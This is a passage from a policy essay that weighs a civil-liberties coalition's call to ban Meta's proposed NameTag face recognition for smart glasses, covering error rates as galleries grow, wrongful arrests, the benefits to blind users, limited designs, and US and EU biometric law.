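The best face recognition software has improved so much since 2019 that a study from that year is a poor guide to the best software of 2026. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in most of NIST's latest search tests, the largest of which used a gallery of 12 million people. The company said its errors in matching visa and border photos had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, and that it was in the top tier for fairness in false matches. IDEMIA chose which results to announce, but they come from NIST's tests.

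NIST still measures differences in false match rates between groups. *FRTE Demographics*, whose results table dates from March 2025, compares portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to produce three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then lists the lowest and highest false match rates among 50 groups.

According to NIST, false matches arise mainly because two people look alike, and the differences between groups appear even in excellent photos. Better cameras would therefore not remove this bias, but they would help with misses, which depend heavily on photo quality and can become more common for dark-skinned people when the picture is underexposed. One possible cause of the bias in false matches is that the developer trained the software on too few faces from some groups.

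The coalition would be fairer to say that many face recognition systems have had this bias and the best have much less of it. Meta could show how biased NameTag is by publishing its error rates for each group.

### How errors grow with the gallery

The chance of at least one false match in a search is 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the error rate for one comparison and N is the number of faces in the gallery. If f is one in a million, a wearer with 500 contacts who passes 2,000 strangers in a day would get about one false match. With 10 million faceprints in the gallery, the limit in Meta's test licence from Rank One, almost every stranger would falsely match someone.

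Meta could prevent this with a stricter match threshold, at the cost of more misses. To see how many, suppose that the similarity scores of different people follow a bell curve, and that the scores for two photos of the same person follow another bell curve of the same width, centred seven standard deviations higher. Real scores are messier, but the pattern is similar:

| Faces in gallery | Chance of a false match per stranger, if f is 1 in a million | f needed to keep that chance at 0.05% | True matches missed at that threshold |
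|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 1 in 1 million | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 20 million | 5% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 in 2 billion | 19% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 1 in 20 billion | 30% |

In this example, a wearer with the largest gallery would get no name for almost a third of the people in it.

The formula does not fit every product. NIST notes that some algorithms search a gallery without making N separate comparisons, and in 2019 a few had false match rates that barely rose with gallery size. NameTag's code seems to have compared faceprints one by one against a threshold, so the formula probably fits it reasonably well.

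Even a small gallery is riskier than the table shows, because people tend to have friends who resemble them. Grother and colleagues cite a government study in which pairing people of the same age, sex and race produced about a hundred times as many false matches as pairing people at random. If 100 of a wearer's 500 contacts share a stranger's age, sex and race, the chance of a false match rises from 0.05% to about 1%.

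Race also affects the rate of false matches because nearly all systems apply one threshold to everyone. A threshold that gives one false match per million comparisons on average may give ten per million for one group and far fewer for another. NIST warns that searches magnify the difference when the affected group is both in the gallery and among the people the software checks. A Black woman at a mostly Black college could therefore get more false matches than a white woman at a mostly white one, even if both had the same number of contacts. Meta could raise the threshold until the worst-affected group had an acceptable false match rate, but the software would then miss more true matches for everyone.

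### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

In June 2026 the ACLU sued on behalf of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman whom police had arrested on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to the town. The details below are allegations from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). The city said it does not comment on pending litigation, according to Kiowa County Press' *Law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*.

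In November 2023 an officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's security footage on a computer screen. The suspect's face was blurry, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe a sergeant in the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran these pictures through a face recognition program. The sergeant reported "a 93% match on facial features" with Dillon.

A score of 93% measures how similar two pictures are, not the chance that they show the same person. How strongly it suggests a match depends on how many innocent people would score as high. Florida's police database, FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If only one wrong image in a million scored 93% or more, a search of FACES would find about 38. Police often search without a minimum score, so the software returns its closest candidates even if the culprit is not in the database.

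The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, phoned Dillon, who denied everything and mentioned a scar running from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell said he was "convinced" it was Dillon. Another officer then showed six photos to the restaurant's manager, who had been on duty but busy during the incident. She wrote that she was "100% percent sure" the man was Dillon.

Her choice added much less evidence than it seemed to. The software had picked Dillon because he looked like the suspect, while the police had picked the other five men because they looked like Dillon. He was therefore likely to look more like the suspect than the others did, even if he was innocent. The lawyers say that police showed witnesses a lineup of this kind in more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests known at the time.

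The manager had also called the suspect a regular customer, but Dillon lived five hours away. Automatic number plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around that date. O'Connell left both facts out of his application for an arrest warrant, along with Dillon's denial. Police never showed any photos to the girl herself.

Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to pay his bond. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026), but his mugshot stayed online and people still ask him about the case.

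In June, the ACLU blamed FACES for the match, although the amended complaint does not name the program. FACES runs on IDEMIA's algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. If the ACLU is right, the false match came from the algorithms of a developer that does very well in NIST's tests. Good test results are little protection when an officer submits a photo of a screen and nobody takes the contrary evidence seriously.

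### Kimberlee Williams and the unknown searcher

Kimberlee Williams's case is closer to what a private wearer might do. In 2019 a woman impersonated customers at several Maryland banks and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent the woman's picture to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. In a letter to police in Montgomery County, Maryland, the ACLU (2026) describes what followed.

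The bank investigator passed the name to the police without saying who had run the search or how. One detective wrote in an email that he did not know how the bank had identified Williams and would need to verify the identification separately, but there is no sign that anyone did. A second detective compared the bank's pictures with photos from an earlier arrest, decided they showed the same woman and applied for a warrant without mentioning face recognition.

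Williams had never been to Maryland, and her Facebook posts showed she was in Oklahoma at the time of the withdrawals. She spent six months in jails in the two states in 2021 before prosecutors dropped the last charges, and she lost her job. The time limit for a malicious prosecution claim has passed, so the ACLU is asking for an apology and changes in policy. It wants police to stop relying on face searches by outsiders, according to the ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*.

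### Race and the known arrests

In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler list 14 cases for the ACLU and note that most involve Black people. The list supports the coalition's statement that false matches have led to false arrests of Black people, but it is weaker evidence that biased software is the reason. Three of the 14 arrests were in Detroit, a mostly Black city. Police may also run more searches on Black suspects or search databases that contain a disproportionate number of Black faces. Williams is white, and police described the suspect in Dillon's case as a white man.

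The total is now at least 16. Dillon's lawyers add Jalil Richardson, whom the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had extradited from North Carolina and held for nearly three months. Neither list includes Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 over a bad cheque. That is few compared with the number of searches police must have run, but there are probably more cases. The warrant application against Williams did not mention face recognition, so a defendant in her position might never learn that police had used it to identify them.

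Some of the people arrested were visibly different from the suspect. According to Yu and Wessler, Porcha Woodruff was heavily pregnant, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man police wanted. People seem to trust the software even when they have good reason to doubt it.

### When nobody has to check

Police are at least supposed to check a match. In Osorio's case, a federal judge ruled in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling lets his lawsuit proceed without deciding whether the detective is liable. Angela Lipps, whom US Marshals arrested in Tennessee, is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for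 six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

A private wearer needs no warrant and has no department policy to follow. He cannot jail anyone, so his mistakes will usually do less damage. But he could confront a man he mistakes for a sex offender, or tell a woman's family that she visited an abortion clinic when she was somewhere else. The victim might never find out why. Dillon's lawyers could reconstruct what happened because the police had kept notes and filed an application in court, whereas a wearer's match might leave no record outside his phone.

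The glasses would have some advantages over the search in Dillon's case. They would often have a better view of the face, and NameTag's code used a threshold, so it could return no match instead of a list of lookalikes. If the gallery held only people the wearer had met, he would often notice a mistake or could ask, "Are you David?"

If the gallery consisted of public accounts, a wearer could not rely on memory to check a match. He might open the profile and compare the photos, as the detective did with Williams, but a false match will usually look convincing because the software picks faces that look alike. Even professional examiners made mistakes about 30% of the time on simulated tasks, according to Dillon's lawyers. The alert in Meta's code, "Person recognized", would give a wearer little reason to doubt the match.

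The number of searches would also be far larger. If the owners of seven million pairs each passed 100 strangers a day, a false match rate of 0.05% would produce 350,000 false matches daily. Most would cause an awkward greeting at worst, but the few that involved an angry or frightened wearer would be much more serious. If the software had the bias that NIST found in 2019, these mistakes would disproportionately affect Black and Asian people.

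Some private matches would also reach the police. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) reports that Jason Killinger was arrested in Reno, Nevada, after a match by the Peppermill casino's face recognition system. A wearer who called the police about a "recognised" fugitive would be giving them the same kind of lead, and the officers might not know it came from smart glasses.

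### Would better software help?

The coalition calls face recognition unreliable and also fears "more intensive and accurate surveillance" of protesters. Both claims can be true, because the software can identify one person correctly and misidentify another. Glasses that often make mistakes can still help a stalker find the woman he is looking for, and even one mistake can seriously harm the person it affects.

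As face recognition improves, the coalition's argument about errors becomes weaker, but most of its other arguments become stronger.

Raising the threshold protects people from false matches and, unlike improving the software, also makes the glasses miss more of those who would rather not be recognised. This makes the feature less useful to the wearer, and few people would want one that rarely recognised anyone, so Meta has a commercial reason not to raise the threshold very far.

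Reducing racial differences in error rates would have mixed effects too. In the border photos that Grother and colleagues tested, the software generally failed to recognize people born in Africa and the Caribbean more often than people born elsewhere. Correcting this would spare them delays at passport gates but also make them easier for an immigration agent or a stalker to follow.

The coalition also makes an argument about race that does not depend on errors. It cites the "long history of over-surveillance and over-policing of minority communities", and even software that never made a mistake would do more harm to people whom police and hostile strangers single out more often. This argument supports a permanent ban better than the 2019 study does. If the coalition objected only that NameTag makes more mistakes about Black and East Asian people, Meta could answer by publishing good test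 results for every group and then release the feature.

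## Blind users and limited versions of the feature

Good test results would answer one objection to NameTag, but Meta would still need a reason to release it. The best reason is that it could help blind people know who is in front of them. The coalition never mentions blind people, and none of the 75 signatories listed by the ACLU of Massachusetts is an organisation representing them. Whether a permanent ban is justified depends partly on how much blind people would gain from the feature and whether Meta could offer it to them in a form that does little harm to others.

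### What blind people want to know

According to Hutchinson, Andrew Bosworth said in July that the most common request Meta gets from blind people is "who's in the room with me?", and that they were asking about people they already know. Bosworth has an obvious interest in saying this and gave no figures, but the need is easy to understand. A blind woman who walks into a meeting often learns that a colleague is there only when he speaks, and if he stays quiet she may never find out.

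Be My Eyes connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video. Its chief executive, Mike Buckley, had talked to Meta "for a year" about glasses that recognise faces. He called them "so important and powerful for this group of humans", the Oman Observer reports. Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind, did not know of a specific plan to offer the glasses at the group's conference but said he would support one. Riccobono's support probably counts for more than Buckley's because Be My Eyes is a Meta partner.

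Some sighted people need similar help. Bosworth mentioned veterans with brain injuries who want to know whom they are talking to and how they know that person. People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, can see a face but have trouble recognising it. The reporter Sadie Dingfelder, who struggled to identify her friends, discovered that she was face-blind after mistaking a stranger in a grocery store for her husband, according to WHYY's *Making Faces*.

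In 2018, years before NameTag, Yuhang Zhao, Shaomei Wu and colleagues described a phone prototype in Facebook Messenger that used tagged photos to recognise a user's Facebook friends. Six people with visual impairments tried it in daily life. Most found it helpful, but they thought it was often inaccurate and had trouble aiming the camera. Glasses would make aiming easier because the camera points wherever the wearer's head does, but a blind person has no particular reason to turn towards someone who is silent.

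Blind people can also get this help from existing products. Microsoft's phone app Seeing AI and OrCam's MyEye, a small camera that attaches to glasses, have both let users save the faces of people they know. *For Meta’s Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (Aboulafia, 2026) confirms that some blind people use face recognition apps, and adds that people have long doubted the apps' accuracy.

The coalition argues that NameTag would be far more dangerous than existing tools because it would be so convenient. Convenience matters just as much to a blind user, who may already have one hand on a cane or a guide dog and would rather not hold up a phone in the other. The coalition could argue that blind people don't need NameTag because they have existing tools, but if a built-in feature would greatly help stalkers, it should help blind people a good deal too.

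### How good the evidence is

Many blind people like the glasses as they are, without face recognition. Wearers can ask the AI assistant what is in front of them, and an accessibility setting makes its answers more detailed, according to UploadVR's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Can Now Give Blind Wearers A Detailed Description*. Lakrout, a blind climber, says in CBS News' *Meta's AI glasses could mean more independence for the blind community* that the glasses "make my life easier" and leave her less tired at the end of the day. They are also cheap for an assistive device. Pratt Institute's *Assistive Technology Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses* (2026) lists them at $299, compared with $1,899 for Envision's specialised glasses.

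The coalition's main demand concerns only face recognition, so it would take none of this away. Blind users would lose the added benefit of hearing people's names, which is smaller and much less well documented.

Even the evidence about the existing glasses comes largely from people with ties to Meta. Techwalla's *Meta Smart Glasses for Blind People Face Serious Privacy Tradeoffs* describes the benefits as real but notes that most are documented in Meta's promotional material, and that nobody has published reliability comparisons with dedicated devices. The American Council of the Blind runs demonstrations and support sessions with money from a Meta grant, according to its *Meta AI Glasses and ACB*. These ties make the praise weaker evidence, but they don't make it false, and blind people have good reasons to work with a company whose product they use.

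Mistakes are also harder for a blind wearer to notice. *Meta's AI-Powered Ray-Bans Are Life-Enhancing for the Blind* reports that the glasses misread the number on the front door of Aaron Preece, who is blind and edits a magazine published by the American Foundation for the Blind. Preece already knew the number, but a blind woman whose glasses wrongly say a friend is there can't check by looking. She could ask "Is that you, David?" and would probably learn to do so before saying anything private.

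### Disabled people who object

Ariana Aboulafia, who leads a project on disability rights and technology at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that Meta wanted to use accessibility as a "Trojan horse" for a tool that endangers people with and without disabilities. She points out that blind passers-by can't see the capture light, and that disabled people are more likely than other people to experience stalking and violence from partners. She also quotes the American Foundation for the Blind, which called the glasses "an accessibility tool only by coincidence". At least one disability organisation, the Autistic Women & Nonbinary Network, signed the March letter published by the Consumer Federation of America.

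Christiane Möller, legal counsel of the German federation of blind and partially sighted people, has a more mixed view. In *Meta hat kein Blinden-Hilfsmittel entwickelt* (Köver, 2026), she says the glasses can bring "a great leap in participation", but calls it a dilemma that blind people may have to give up their privacy in return. She has chosen not to own a pair. She was discussing the current glasses, not NameTag.

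Bosworth's remarks support Aboulafia's suspicion that blind people were never the main market. "You'd use it. I'd use it," he told his interviewer, describing parties where he can't remember a guest's name. *ID By Eyeglasses* reports that he had already suggested in 2021 that Facebook's glasses could remind wearers of the names of people they had met. Blind people would gain just as much from the feature whatever Meta's motives were, but the motives matter more for predicting whether Meta would keep the feature limited to them.

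Blind wearers also have a reason to want strict limits. Aled Brassington, an optometrist near Manchester, reports that most people who buy Meta's glasses from him have a visual impairment or a learning difficulty. After British newspapers began writing about "pervert glasses", his patients worried that strangers would assume the worst of them, according to SmarterArticles' *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (2026). This suspicion would probably grow if Meta released a version that named strangers, because a passer-by couldn't tell whether a wearer was blind and looking for friends or was identifying women on a train.

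### Five versions compared

The coalition claims that no safeguard could resolve its concerns, and the best way to test that claim is to look at particular versions of NameTag. No known study compares these versions, so the analysis below is inferred from how each would work.

| Version | Who the glasses can name | What a stalker or agent could still do | What a blind user gains or loses |
|---|---|---|---|
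| Contacts only | People connected to the wearer on a Meta platform | Spot a former partner who is still connected; get a target to accept a fake account | Gets many friends without any setup; loses people who don't use Meta's platforms |
| Public accounts | Strangers with public accounts | Name people at a clinic, a protest or a station | Gets the names of strangers, which sighted people don't have either |
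| Opt-in | People who have enrolled | Pressure or trick someone into enrolling | Gets friends who agree; loses those who refuse or can't enrol |
| Certified blind users only | Depends on the gallery | Borrow a pair, fake a certificate or unlock the software | Keeps the benefit of whichever gallery Meta uses, but has to prove a disability |
| Faces the wearer has labelled | Anyone whose face the wearer has saved | Get alerts about a victim or a regular protester | Gets everyone she chooses to save, with or without an account |

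**Contacts only.** The safety of this version depends on what Meta counts as a contact. Anyone can follow a public Instagram account without the owner's approval. If following were enough, a man could follow a woman's public account and his glasses would then name her in the street. The only added step, compared with the public-account version, would be following her first. Meta could avoid this by requiring both people to have accepted the connection. Even then, someone who accepted a friend request in 2015 to share holiday photos may not want the other person's glasses to recognise her.

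Blind people's needs provide little support for the version that recognizes people with public accounts. According to Bosworth, blind people asked about people they know, and sighted people can't learn a stranger's name by looking at him. A blind woman might find this version useful when meeting someone for the first time, but he could introduce himself. It would give her very little that the other versions don't, and it would take a great deal of privacy from strangers, such as those outside a clinic.

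Under an opt-in system, people could agree to be recognised by every wearer or approve each wearer separately. If a drag artist agreed to be recognised by every wearer so that fans could greet her, a man who wanted to follow her home could also identify her. With separate approval, a blind woman would ask her friend David for permission, he would approve the request on his phone, and only her glasses would recognise him.

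An abuser could still pressure his partner into approving him, or pick up her phone and do it himself. But Meta could contact her, which it can't do with most bystanders, so warnings like the AirTag alerts would be much easier to provide. Every few months, it could remind everyone who has enrolled whose glasses can recognise them, and let them withdraw. A woman who had left her abuser would then have a good chance of finding out that his glasses could still recognise her, provided he no longer controlled her phone.

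Limiting recognition to people who opt in would also deprive blind people of one protective use. A blind woman can't see her violent former husband waiting across the road. Glasses that recognised him could warn her, but he would never agree to be recognised.

One limited version of the feature would be open only to certified blind users. Meta already works with organisations that could check eligibility. Digital Trends' *Meta’s creepy smart glasses just found their best use case yet* reports that Meta has joined with the Blinded Veterans Association and the nonprofit TechSoup to make glasses available to more than 130,000 legally blind US veterans, who apply through the association. In Ireland, an association for people with sight loss is distributing 15,000 donated pairs, Köver reports.

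Even if all 130,000 veterans wore the glasses, their pairs would equal less than 2% of those sold in 2025. Misuse would presumably fall roughly in line with the number of users, and probably further, since someone who has to borrow a blind relative's glasses is unlikely to use them on a whim. Determined people would find ways around the certification check. Buchodi got NameTag's dormant code to run on a phone, and someone with the same skills might be able to disable the check. Federal agents would have little reason to try, because Mobile Fortify already gives them more than NameTag would.

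The restriction would exclude Dingfelder and the veterans with brain injuries. Meta could accept certificates for those conditions too, but each new category would make cheating easier. The limit also might not last, since Meta planned in 2025 to launch the feature for blind people first and then release it generally.

**Labelled faces.** This version comes closest to what Bosworth says blind people asked for. It also resembles some text in Meta's app, which in May called the feature "Connections" and invited users to "remember the people you met", according to WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*. It would work for a grandmother who has never had a Facebook account.

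The best argument for labelled faces is that they would give blind people only an ability their sighted friends already have. People don't ask permission before remembering a face. If someone doesn't mind his sighted colleagues recognising him across a room, it seems unfair for him to object when a blind colleague uses the glasses to do the same.

The argument is much weaker for sighted wearers, who can already recognise people they know. The feature would mainly remind them of forgotten names and point out faces they would otherwise overlook, and the second use would help an abuser looking for his former partner in a crowd. Limiting labelled faces to certified blind users would therefore keep most of the benefit and remove most of the danger.

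Meta would also have to decide whether a wearer can add a face from a photograph, as a private investigator would need to. In a March letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), three Democratic senators accepted that face recognition "may offer real benefits" for blind people, but asked how Meta would verify that everyone in a library of uploaded faces had given informed consent. Requiring an in-person introduction would make secret enrolment harder, but a wearer could still secretly enrol someone during an ordinary conversation.

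### Scanning everyone to find a friend

An opt-in version would still process the faces of people who haven't opted in, because the phone has to compute a faceprint of every passer-by before it can tell who has enrolled. If a blind woman with 50 enrolled friends passes 2,000 strangers and one of those friends at a station, her phone has to compute 2,001 faceprints to announce one name. None of the 2,000 strangers agreed to this. Versions limited to the user's contacts or to faces the user has labelled have the same problem.

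Meta could greatly reduce the number of faceprints by running recognition only when the wearer asks. If she asks who is present in a room of 20 people, her phone computes 20 faceprints and then stops. This would also reduce mistakes. If, for example, one in a million comparisons produced a false match, checking 2,000 strangers against 50 friends would give about a 10% chance of at least one wrong name, while checking 20 people would give about a 0.1% chance. The wearer would no longer be alerted when a friend passes in the street, but she could still find out who is in the room.

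Meta could also delete the faceprint of anyone who isn't in the gallery as soon as the comparison ends. The phone would hold it in working memory for perhaps a fraction of a second and never save it. Nobody could later match it to a name, steal it or subpoena it, and the wearer wouldn't accumulate a "pending" folder of strangers' faceprints. It is hard to identify any further harm to a passer-by whom the software correctly fails to recognise.

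Deleting the faceprint doesn't help people who are in the gallery, since the wearer has already learned their name. The phone has also still analysed a stranger's face without the stranger's consent. And deletion achieves little if the picture is kept, since anyone who has the picture can compute the faceprint again.

Meta could match faces on the phone and delete every faceprint, yet still receive pictures of the same bystanders. When a blind wearer asks the assistant what she is looking at, the glasses send the image to Meta's servers, and human contractors may review some of the footage, according to Techwalla. Deleting the faceprints would mean little unless Meta also deleted those images or blurred the faces before uploading them. But blurring could prevent the assistant from telling blind users whether someone is smiling, which they may want to know.

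Outside researchers could check whether the app saved faceprints on the phone, but not whether Meta's servers had really deleted the images.

Blind people might also be able to learn who is in the room without face recognition. David's phone, for example, could send out a coded Bluetooth signal that only approved people's phones can read, and his blind friend's glasses could then tell her that he is nearby. The signal would not reliably tell her which voice at the table is his, and it would fail if he had left his phone in his coat. An abuser could also misuse it on a partner whose phone he controls. Even so, it supports Aboulafia's view that "an accessible tool does not have to be an intrusive one".

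### Where the coalition's claim holds

The coalition's arguments succeed against the public-account version. It would let wearers name strangers without their consent, no opt-out could reach everyone affected, and blind people have little need for it. The arguments also succeed against a contacts-only version that would name anyone the wearer follows.

The coalition's arguments against selling the other versions to everybody are strong but not decisive. These versions would still leave people exposed to abusers and agents they have already met. Most sighted wearers would gain fairly little from the feature, so it seems reasonable to refuse it to them to protect people at risk, but someone who thinks such misuse would be rare could reasonably disagree.

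The arguments weaken the case for a version restricted to certified blind users but do not defeat it, especially if David has to approve each wearer, the glasses scan only on request, and the phone deletes every unmatched faceprint and the image it came from. That design would prevent nearly all the harms described in the letter. The coalition's claim that no design change could resolve its concerns is too strong here, unless a scan lasting a fraction of a second is a serious wrong in itself. If it is, the same objection applies to the phone apps that blind people already use, and the coalition has not said those apps should disappear.

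Distrust of Meta remains a good objection even to this version, because an ordinary software update could extend it to every customer. Meta could make that harder by never holding the gallery of faceprints. David's phone could send his faceprint, encrypted, directly to his friend's phone, so Meta would have no collection to open up later. But Meta would still control the software on both phones and could change it.

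These limits would also burden blind users. A blind woman would have to prove her disability and ask everyone she knows for permission. A colleague who dislikes her could refuse, and if he then sat silently in a meeting, she might not know he was there, though everyone else could see him.

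## Existing law and proposed limits

A law could hold Meta to limits that it might otherwise drop in a software update, but the coalition thinks no adequate law exists. In the letter published by the ACLU of Massachusetts, the signatories write that society has not "established laws or regulations to protect civil rights, civil liberties, and personal safety". They also mention that Meta has paid over $2 billion to settle claims about biometric data. Meta paid because Illinois and Texas already required consent for faceprints, so the statement is wrong if read literally. It is much closer to the truth in most other states, and for people who need protection from the wearer as well as from Meta.

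### What Illinois requires

Under Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), before a private entity collects a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell them in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get their written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data and may not sell the data. People can sue over violations themselves, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois noted in *Patterson v. Respondus, Inc.* (2022), whereas most US privacy laws leave enforcement to officials.

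A person who wins a lawsuit can collect $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In Rosenbach v. Six Flags (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people can sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself, such as identity theft. If NameTag collected the faceprints of a million people in Illinois without their consent, Meta could owe $1 billion even if it had only been negligent.

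On a plain reading, the act would come close to banning NameTag on the streets of Chicago, because NameTag would scan every passer-by and no wearer could collect written releases from them all. This would be true whether the gallery held millions of public accounts or a blind woman's 50 closest friends.

### Would the act protect a bystander?

Courts have sometimes read the act more narrowly. Clayton Zellmer, who had no Facebook account, sued Meta because Facebook had analysed his face in photos that other people uploaded. In 2022 Judge James Donato let one of Zellmer's two claims proceed, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric data privacy claims proceed against Meta and Google*. But in 2024 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled for Meta. It found that the numbers Facebook computed for an unrecognised face could not identify anyone, and Facebook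 had discarded them almost immediately.

Meta could use that ruling to defend a version of NameTag that immediately deletes the faceprints of people it doesn't recognise. The ruling would be much less help in defending the code found in June, with its "pending" folder. It also doesn't bind courts in Illinois. *Augmented Reality Filters May Violate Privacy Law* (Goldman, 2024) describes a case there, Hartman v. Meta, about Messenger filters that put bunny ears or whiskers on a user's face. The court refused to dismiss the case because the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that Meta's face scans were "capable of identifying" people. That reasoning should apply at least as well to software whose purpose is to identify people.

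Meta also argues in the Hartman case that its terms of service make California law apply instead of Illinois law. Judge Nancy Rosenstengel considered this argument in *Memorandum and Order* and later refused to end the case on that ground. In May 2026 she allowed Meta to take the question to an appeals court, according to Beecher Local's *Meta to ask appeals court to end biometrics suit over Messenger filters* (2026). If Meta wins, its users in Illinois could lose the act's protection. A bystander who has never had a Meta account has not accepted any terms, so she might be better protected than a user.

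It is less clear that Meta would be collecting a bystander's faceprint, because NameTag matched faces on the wearer's phone. In Barnett v. Apple (2022), an Illinois appeals court threw out a claim about the face and fingerprint data that unlocks an iPhone, because the data stayed on devices that the users controlled. But those users had chosen to enrol, unlike a bystander. Meta's servers were also meant to fill NameTag's gallery, which gives Meta a larger role than Apple had.

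If a court decided that the wearer was the collector, he might be liable, because the act's definition of a private entity includes individuals. A woman he scanned on a train could then sue him, but she would first have to learn his name and find out that he had scanned her.

### Texas and the Federal Trade Commission

Texas also requires companies to get informed consent before capturing biometric identifiers, as Robertson explained in *Texas is suing Meta over Facebook facial recognition*. The consent doesn't have to be in writing. The law applies only to capture for a commercial purpose, so it would cover Meta but usually not a man who wants to know a stranger's name. It might cover a pickup artist who earns money from his videos.

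Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Texas law, so bystanders cannot sue under it themselves. Texas sued Meta in 2022 on behalf of both users and non-users of its platforms, according to Michigan Public's *Texas sues Meta, saying it misused facial recognition data* (2022). The state sought penalties of $25,000 per violation and alleged that Facebook ran face recognition on every photo uploaded to Instagram, "with no way for Instagram users (or non-users) to know about it", Fortune (2022) reported. Meta settled in 2024, so no court decided whether Texas was right about non-users.

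The Federal Trade Commission's 2019 order protects Facebook's users, but not passers-by without an account. The agency had accused Facebook of, among other things, deceiving people about its face recognition settings, according to virtual.reality.news. Under the order, Facebook must clearly explain how it will use a user's faceprint and obtain express consent before creating one. This could be a serious obstacle to the most harmful version of NameTag, since Meta would apparently have to ask the owners of public Instagram accounts before adding their faces to a gallery. The coalition could have used this point, but its letter mentions the order only for the penalty and the product reviews.

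The FTC would have to enforce the order. EPIC's February request to block the feature also went to regulators in nine states, including California, Colorado and New Jersey. Most of those states require companies to get consent before processing biometric data to identify someone, though individuals generally can't sue. EPIC also signed the April letter. In its request, EPIC assumed that regulators already have the power to stop NameTag, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's statement that society has no laws against it.

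### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. For someone walking past a person wearing smart glasses, the only realistic exception is explicit consent. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, and individuals can sue.

The regulation exempts purely personal or household activities. In Ryneš (2014), the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the GDPR's predecessor, that a Czech man's use of a home security camera did not qualify because the camera also filmed the public footpath. A wearer who scanned strangers in the street could therefore have legal duties of his own. Under the GDPR's preamble, the exemption does not cover companies that provide the means for such personal uses, although Meta could argue that it doesn't control what happens on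 a customer's phone.

Europeans have stronger legal protection than most Americans, but enforcement can be slow. One complainant waited more than five years for Hamburg's regulator to deal with PimEyes. Meta would be easier to pursue than PimEyes because it has a European headquarters in Dublin and a great deal to lose.

| Law | Binds Meta? | Binds a private wearer? | Who can act for a bystander |
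|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Yes, if Meta collects the faceprint and no exemption applies | Possibly | The bystander |
| Texas act | Yes | Only if he has a commercial purpose | The attorney general |
| FTC order | Yes, for its users' faceprints | No | The FTC, but only if the bystander is also a Meta user |
| GDPR | Probably | Probably, if he scans strangers in public | Regulators or the bystander |
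| Stalking and harassment laws | Not normally | Yes, once his conduct is serious enough | Police, prosecutors and sometimes the bystander |

The biggest gap in the table is that few American laws outside Illinois would forbid a wearer to identify a stranger. Stalking laws usually require repeated conduct that causes fear, so a man who learns a woman's name on a train has not broken them. He may break them later if he uses the name to follow her.

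### Meta's record

The coalition uses Meta's history mainly to argue that consumers have "no reason to trust" the company. The amounts it cites are correct. Meta settled the Illinois class action over photo tagging for $650 million and the Texas suit for $1.4 billion, a total of $2.05 billion. The FTC's $5 billion penalty in 2019 covered many privacy violations, only one of which involved face recognition settings. Because Meta settled these cases, they are weaker evidence of wrongdoing than verdicts would be, but the size of the Texas settlement suggests that Meta did not consider the claim trivial.

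In November 2021 Meta announced that it would shut down face recognition on Facebook. In a passage quoted by Senator Markey's office, it said that the helpful uses "need to be weighed against growing concerns" about the technology as a whole. The coalition's claim that Meta "was just recently forced to abandon" the technology is too strong. No court or regulator had ordered the shutdown, though the Illinois settlement had won final approval earlier that year and may well have influenced the decision. Meta also complained in its announcement that regulators had yet to provide clear rules, and the coalition agreed with it on that point.

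The shutdown matters more as evidence that voluntary promises may not last, since a little over four years later Meta was putting NameTag's first components into its phone app.

The coalition also writes that Meta "dismantled" its privacy review process in January 2025, citing The New York Times. The Times article, as carried by the Oman Observer, described the process as relaxed. The details in the coalition's letter, smaller privacy teams and shorter deadlines, fit "relaxed" better than "dismantled". A weaker review is still a good reason to doubt that Meta would notice or act on the dangers of a new product.

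Illinois residents sued, Meta paid, and Facebook stopped recognising faces, which is roughly how a privacy law should work, but the change did not last. The two settlements and the penalty total about $7 billion over five years, which is less than two weeks of Meta's revenue at its 2025 level of around $200 billion a year. Penalties of this size may persuade the company to drop a feature that matters little to its business, but they may not be enough to deter it from offering one that Zuckerberg hopes will set its glasses apart.

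### The lawsuit over NameTag

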